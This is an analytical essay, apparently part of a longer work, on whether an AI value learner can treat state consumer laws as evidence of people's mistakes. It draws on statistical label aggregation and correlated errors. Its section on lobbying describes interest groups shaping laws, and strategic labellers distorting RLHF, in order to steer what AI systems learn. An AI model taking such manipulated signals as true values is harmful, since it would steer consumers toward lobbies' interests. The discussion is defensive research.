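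Legislators were an unreliable source on where their bills came from. The reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills. Half knew they had sponsored a model bill, but 20 did not know their bill's origin or claimed to have written at least part of it. One Pennsylvania legislator was stunned to learn he had signed on to 72 copied bills.

A law's title can be just as misleading. The Asbestos Transparency Act came from the American Legislative Exchange Council, an industry-supported group that writes model bills. Legislators introduced it in at least 32 states, and 12 enacted it. Its Colorado sponsor said transparency "helps all consumers", but the act required people with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, to seek money from a compensation trust before suing a company. A value learner that sorted laws by title would probably have filed it under consumer protection.

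Text matching misses bills that reword a group's idea, and a match does not show that the idea was bad. Some of the copied bills increased penalties for human trafficking, and the Russell Sage Foundation's small loan law was also a model bill.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

These clues suggest which laws to discount but not by how much. Statisticians have worked since the 1970s on a similar problem in medicine, where patient records contain errors and often can't be checked against the truth. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the truth.

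To apply their method to laws, one would treat each state as an observer and each kind of choice, such as taking a two-week loan, as a patient. A state that restricts the choice has labelled it a mistake. *DAiSEE* (2016), a project that used the method to label video clips for signs of boredom and engagement, describes a procedure that would look like this for laws:

1. Estimate the correct label for each choice from all the states' labels, for example by majority vote.
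2. Treat those estimates as correct and work out how often each state errs.
3. Estimate the labels again, giving more weight to the states that erred less.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle.

This works because accurate sources agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do. Suppose sources A, B and C label several hundred kinds of choice, and each is as accurate on mistaken choices as on sound ones. A and B agree on 74 percent of the choices, A and C on 66 percent, and B and C on 62 percent. If their errors are independent and all three do better than chance, A must be right 90 percent of the time, B 80 percent and C 70 percent. A and B are both right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent of choices and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 percent, which adds up to the 74 percent on which they agree.

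Two sources would give only one agreement figure, which is not enough to estimate two unknown accuracies. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* therefore argues for using three observers, and gives an example with three radiologists.

Even with three sources, the same agreement figures would arise if A were right only 10 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C 30 percent. So anyone using the method has to assume that the sources are mostly better than chance. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar problem with inferring values from behaviour, because the same behaviour fits a set of values and its exact opposite equally well.

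*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) extended the approach from human observers to rules of thumb. Suppose a biologist wants a program to find sentences reporting that a gene causes a disease. She might write one rule that looks up known gene-disease pairs in a database, and another that looks for certain phrases. Each rule labels some sentences and skips the rest. The method then finds the rule accuracies that would make the observed pattern of labels most likely, and uses them to calculate the probability that each sentence reports a cause. It trains a classifier on those probabilities, so doubtful labels have less influence. On texts from news, genomics and drug research, this beat an earlier automatic method by an average of 2.34 points on a standard 100-point score.

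Data programming suits laws in one respect, because a state with no law on a choice can count as abstaining rather than as voting that the choice is sound. A value learner could also add rules that do not come from law, such as one based on whether most borrowers underestimate how long they will take to repay.

But the basic theorem of Ratner and colleagues assumes that each rule is right 80 to 90 percent of the time. They call the range arbitrary but say it roughly matches the accuracy of the rules their users write. There is no comparable evidence that laws identify mistakes this accurately.

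### Why agreement among states is weak evidence

The basic versions of both methods assume that sources err independently. This means that once we know whether a choice is a mistake, learning that Ohio got it wrong doesn't help us predict whether Indiana did. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states this assumption and a second one, that each source behaves the same way throughout. Independence is plainly false for laws, because states copy one another and face the same lobbies. The second assumption is doubtful, since a state's legislature had different members, voters and lobbyists in 1890 than in 2020.

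Copying can reverse the results. Suppose a research group is right about 90 percent of choices and two states are each right about 70 percent, but one state copies every law the other passes. The researchers agree with each state on 66 percent of choices, and the states agree with each other on all of them. The calculation from the previous example would give an accuracy of 100 percent for each state and only 66 percent for the researchers. Medical tests can have linked errors too, and Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, studied how this affects estimates of their accuracy.

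Researchers can measure how states' laws are linked. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, followed 602 state policies from the 1950s to the 2010s. Until 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was adoption by nearby states. Since then, it has been adoption by states under the same party's control. In licensing, Carollo and colleagues found that California, New York and Texas were between them the first to regulate about a quarter of the occupations studied. They also found that neighbours' laws mattered throughout their 150 years of data, and saw no sign that party divisions over licensing had grown.

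A state that copies its neighbour's law only after seeing whether it works adds information. DellaVigna and Kim think this learning could explain part of the earlier pattern. It is less likely to explain the recent one. In the last two decades of their data, states became more likely to pass a party's laws after that party took full control of the government, though consumers' needs presumably had not changed. They caution that most of their findings describe patterns and do not establish causes.

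A standard formula shows how much information is lost when sources share errors. If n sources have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose 48 states have laws on some choice and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. The laws are then worth 48 / (1 + 47 × 0.3) = 48 / 15.1, or about 3.2 independent laws. Doubling the number of states would raise this only to 3.25.

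The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration. To measure the real one, researchers would need to know which laws were wrong. They could not use the correlation between the laws themselves, because states also pass similar laws when they all judge correctly.

Researchers have made this measurement for AI models that grade other models' answers, since they can compare the grades with trusted ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten such judges, so the ten gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. They warn that this figure does not predict how often the majority will be right. More accurate judges were not more independent. Three leading models from different companies were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have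 by chance.

Adding more sources may not help at all. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a method that ignores links between judges can keep getting a fixed share of answers wrong however many judges it adds, even if each judge does better than chance.

Two methods partly solve this problem. In data programming, users can declare that two rules are similar, and the program adjusts for the similarity. A value learner could do the same with laws that share a text, counting 12 copies of one model bill as little more than one law. Balasubramanian and colleagues instead estimate the links between judges from their votes, and their method did better than the older ones on three real sets of labels.

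Neither remedy works against a lobby that is active in every state. Funeral directors have associations all over the country, but future casket buyers have none. State laws could therefore agree about caskets, and disagree about products with weaker lobbies, for reasons unrelated to buyers' mistakes. If a statistical model uses one hidden variable to explain the pattern of agreement, that variable could reflect the lobby's strength, and the value learner could mistake it for the truth about the choice.

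Dawid and Skene's model also assumes that each item has one correct label. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) tested the model on data in which people disagreed about what was unsafe, and found that it treated the minority's legitimate disagreement as incompetence. A two-week loan may be a mistake for most borrowers in one state and sound for most in another, perhaps because cheaper credit is available in the first. If the two states' laws differ for that reason, both laws could be right, but the model would count one as an error.

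Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find out which judges are accurate and which make the same mistakes. For laws, the trusted answers would have to come from somewhere other than legislatures.

### Checks that do not depend on legislators

One outside check is how a law affected consumers. Economists have measured such effects for some laws, including the fall in mothers' deaths after states licensed midwives. But a law can help people who were not making a mistake, so a good result shows only that the law was useful. Good studies are also scarce. DellaVigna and Kim searched 11,316 economics working papers from about a decade and found only 53 state policies that met their criteria, compared with the 549 they took from a database of state laws.

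A second check is to look at what well-informed people choose for themselves. If funeral directors buried their own parents in plain wooden caskets, that would suggest that customers who pay for bronze are overspending. But informed people differ from everyone else in other ways. A loan officer may never take a two-week loan simply because he has a steady salary and a credit card, so his choice is weak evidence about whether the loan suits a cleaner whose car has broken down. A better test would be to explain the loan to randomly chosen borrowers and compare their choices with those of borrowers who got no explanation. This avoids comparing different kinds of people, but the result depends on the explanation. One that dwelt on borrowers who ended up in trouble might scare off people for whom the loan was sound.

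The third check is whether the people a law protects endorse it afterwards. Drivers who have used a rear-view camera can judge it better than those who haven't. But people get used to rules and may never see the alternative. In the home-repair survey by Farronato and her co-authors, far more people favoured licensing than opposed it, although many did not know whether the law required a licence for their own job. A survey may also miss the people a law harmed. For example, a survey of a lender's current customers would miss those it turned away because of a cap.

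Some answers may not reflect any real opinion, because someone who has never thought about who should be allowed to sell caskets will still answer a question about it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people who rate AI models' answers often have no genuine preference between them, and that researchers should test for this before deciding how to combine the ratings.

The three checks have different weaknesses, so they are less likely than 48 legislatures to be wrong together. Hossain and colleagues found a similar benefit from variety among AI judges. Six leading judges were equivalent to 1.88 independent ones, and adding five weaker judges, which tended to make different mistakes, raised this to 3.83.

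A value learner could use the choices that the checks have settled to estimate the discount for the rest. Suppose the checks show that 100 kinds of choice are mistaken and 100 are sound. The learner then looks up which of these choices the law restricts and sorts those laws by the clues to their origin.

| Kind of law | Mistaken choices it restricts | Sound choices it restricts | Chance that a new choice is a mistake if such a law restricts it |
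|---|---|---|---|
| An organised group sought it, and it exempts the group's members | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 60% |
| Neither is true | 20 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 80% |

The last column assumes that the learner started at 50 percent for the new choice. The discount is the difference between 80 and 60 percent. The learner did not need to know how much anyone had spent on lobbying or what legislators cared about to find it.

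Nobody has tried this step with real laws, and it would be hard. Researchers have probably settled far fewer than 200 choices, and they tend to study controversial laws, which may not be typical. With so few cases, the figures would also be unreliable. If laws of the second kind had restricted ten sound choices instead of five, the 80 percent figure would fall to 67 percent.

### Lobbying for laws that train AI systems

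A discount the learner estimated from past laws may be too small for future ones, because a law becomes more valuable to the group that wants it once AI systems use laws to learn which choices are mistakes. Suppose a casket law is worth $2 million a year to the funeral homes of one small state. If AI shopping assistants took the law as a sign that buying from independent sellers was a mistake, they might steer customers in other states back to funeral homes. If that were worth another $10 million a year, the industry could afford to spend six times as much on influencing the same legislature, and harmful laws would pass more often.

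Nay raised a related worry in January 2023, when AI could barely do a lobbyist's job. But the model he tested was already far better than its predecessor, which had judged bills' relevance correctly only 52 percent of the time. Nay feared that AI lobbying could slowly move policy away from what citizens want while still appearing close to it. He wanted AI to learn from law but not to make it, and he asked whether lobbying disclosure laws should change. If AI systems treat the law as evidence of people's values, interest groups also have a reason to use the law to influence AI.

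Researchers have studied this kind of manipulation in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare an AI model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that these people become strategic once they understand how the system combines their comparisons.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single strategic person can do great damage. In their example, one labeller who disagrees strongly with all the others pretends to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, and the exaggeration shifts the system toward what that labeller wants. They also proved that a method that never rewards lying achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare, where k is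 the number of labellers, because such a method must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a partial remedy that uses the median. Suppose five people are asked how many hours of training barbers need, and they answer 100, 120, 140, 160 and 400. The average is 184 and the median is 140. If the last person says 4,000 instead, the average rises to 904 but the median stays at 140. With some further assumptions, they showed that a rule of this kind leaves people little to gain from lying and approaches the best result as the numbers of people and answers grow.

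*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) adds that manipulation matters little when labellers have clear-cut preferences, because they can then misreport only which option they prefer, not how strongly they prefer it. Like grandfathering, this is a reason for a value learner to pay more attention to whether a state restricts a choice than to how severely it does so.

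These results protect less against lobbies than they seem to, because they assume that each labeller controls only their own answers, while an interest group can change the answers of many legislatures. If the group wins over three of the five people in the barber example, it also controls the median.

Paying people to be honest does not help either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that encourage people to answer truthfully even when nobody can check their answers. A developer could pay survey respondents this way, but not state legislatures.

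Groups could also learn to hide the clues to a law's origin. If the learner discounts laws that grandfather incumbents, an association can instead accept an exam that its members will pass easily. If the learner looks for copied text, a lobbyist can have an AI model reword the bill for each state. Developers could keep the discount rule secret, but then the public could not check how an AI system judged laws.

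A value learner could rely more on laws that passed before anyone trained AI systems on legislation, since nobody sought those laws to influence AI. But those laws still reflect older lobbying, and they don't address products that did not exist at the time.

### Whether the discount assumes what it was meant to find

A deeper objection is that the method is circular. A learner cannot infer values from behaviour alone, so it uses laws to get the missing assumptions from society instead of from a programmer. But to discount a law, it already needs a theory of politics to judge which laws would have passed anyway, and a theory of welfare to judge what counts as a mistake.

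The outside checks also depend on a theory of welfare. Suppose a woman takes out a loan and regrets it six months later. To count her regret as evidence of a mistake, the learner must assume that she judges better now than when she borrowed. She may, because she now knows what the loan cost, but she may also have forgotten how badly she needed the money. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that errors in human feedback are not random noise around the truth, so learning what people want becomes a task of "judging the judges". If legislators are the judges, the learner needs some standard other than the law to judge them by.

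This objection means the learner can't estimate the discount without assumptions, but weak assumptions are enough for some cases. Suppose a borrower expected to repay in two weeks, took five months, and says she would not have borrowed if she had known. Her borrowing was a mistake under almost any theory of welfare. The learner can settle cases like hers without deciding what a good life is, and use them to test laws.

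The learner can also use a range of political theories and compare their results. In the earlier example of a law that restricts a loan, if lobbying for the law could have been anywhere from none to strong, the learner could still put the chance that most borrowers were mistaken between 57 and 76 percent. Suppose a survey of borrowers' repayment forecasts then gives a result that is four times as likely if most are mistaken as if most are not. This would raise the range to between 84 and 93 percent. Without the law as evidence, the survey would raise the chance from 50 to 80 percent.

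Theories of politics also make testable predictions. If exempt members push for excessive rules, laws with generous grandfathering should do less good than similar laws without it. Researchers could compare the two, and if they found no difference, the learner should stop discounting laws for grandfathering. Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd accounts of a person can't be ruled out this way, because they predict exactly the same behaviour as the sensible ones.

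The assumptions about welfare are harder to test. If a borrower wants a loan when taking it out, later regrets it, and later still would take it again, the learner cannot determine from more data which of these judgements to follow. In that case, the learner could leave the choice unlabelled, regardless of the law.
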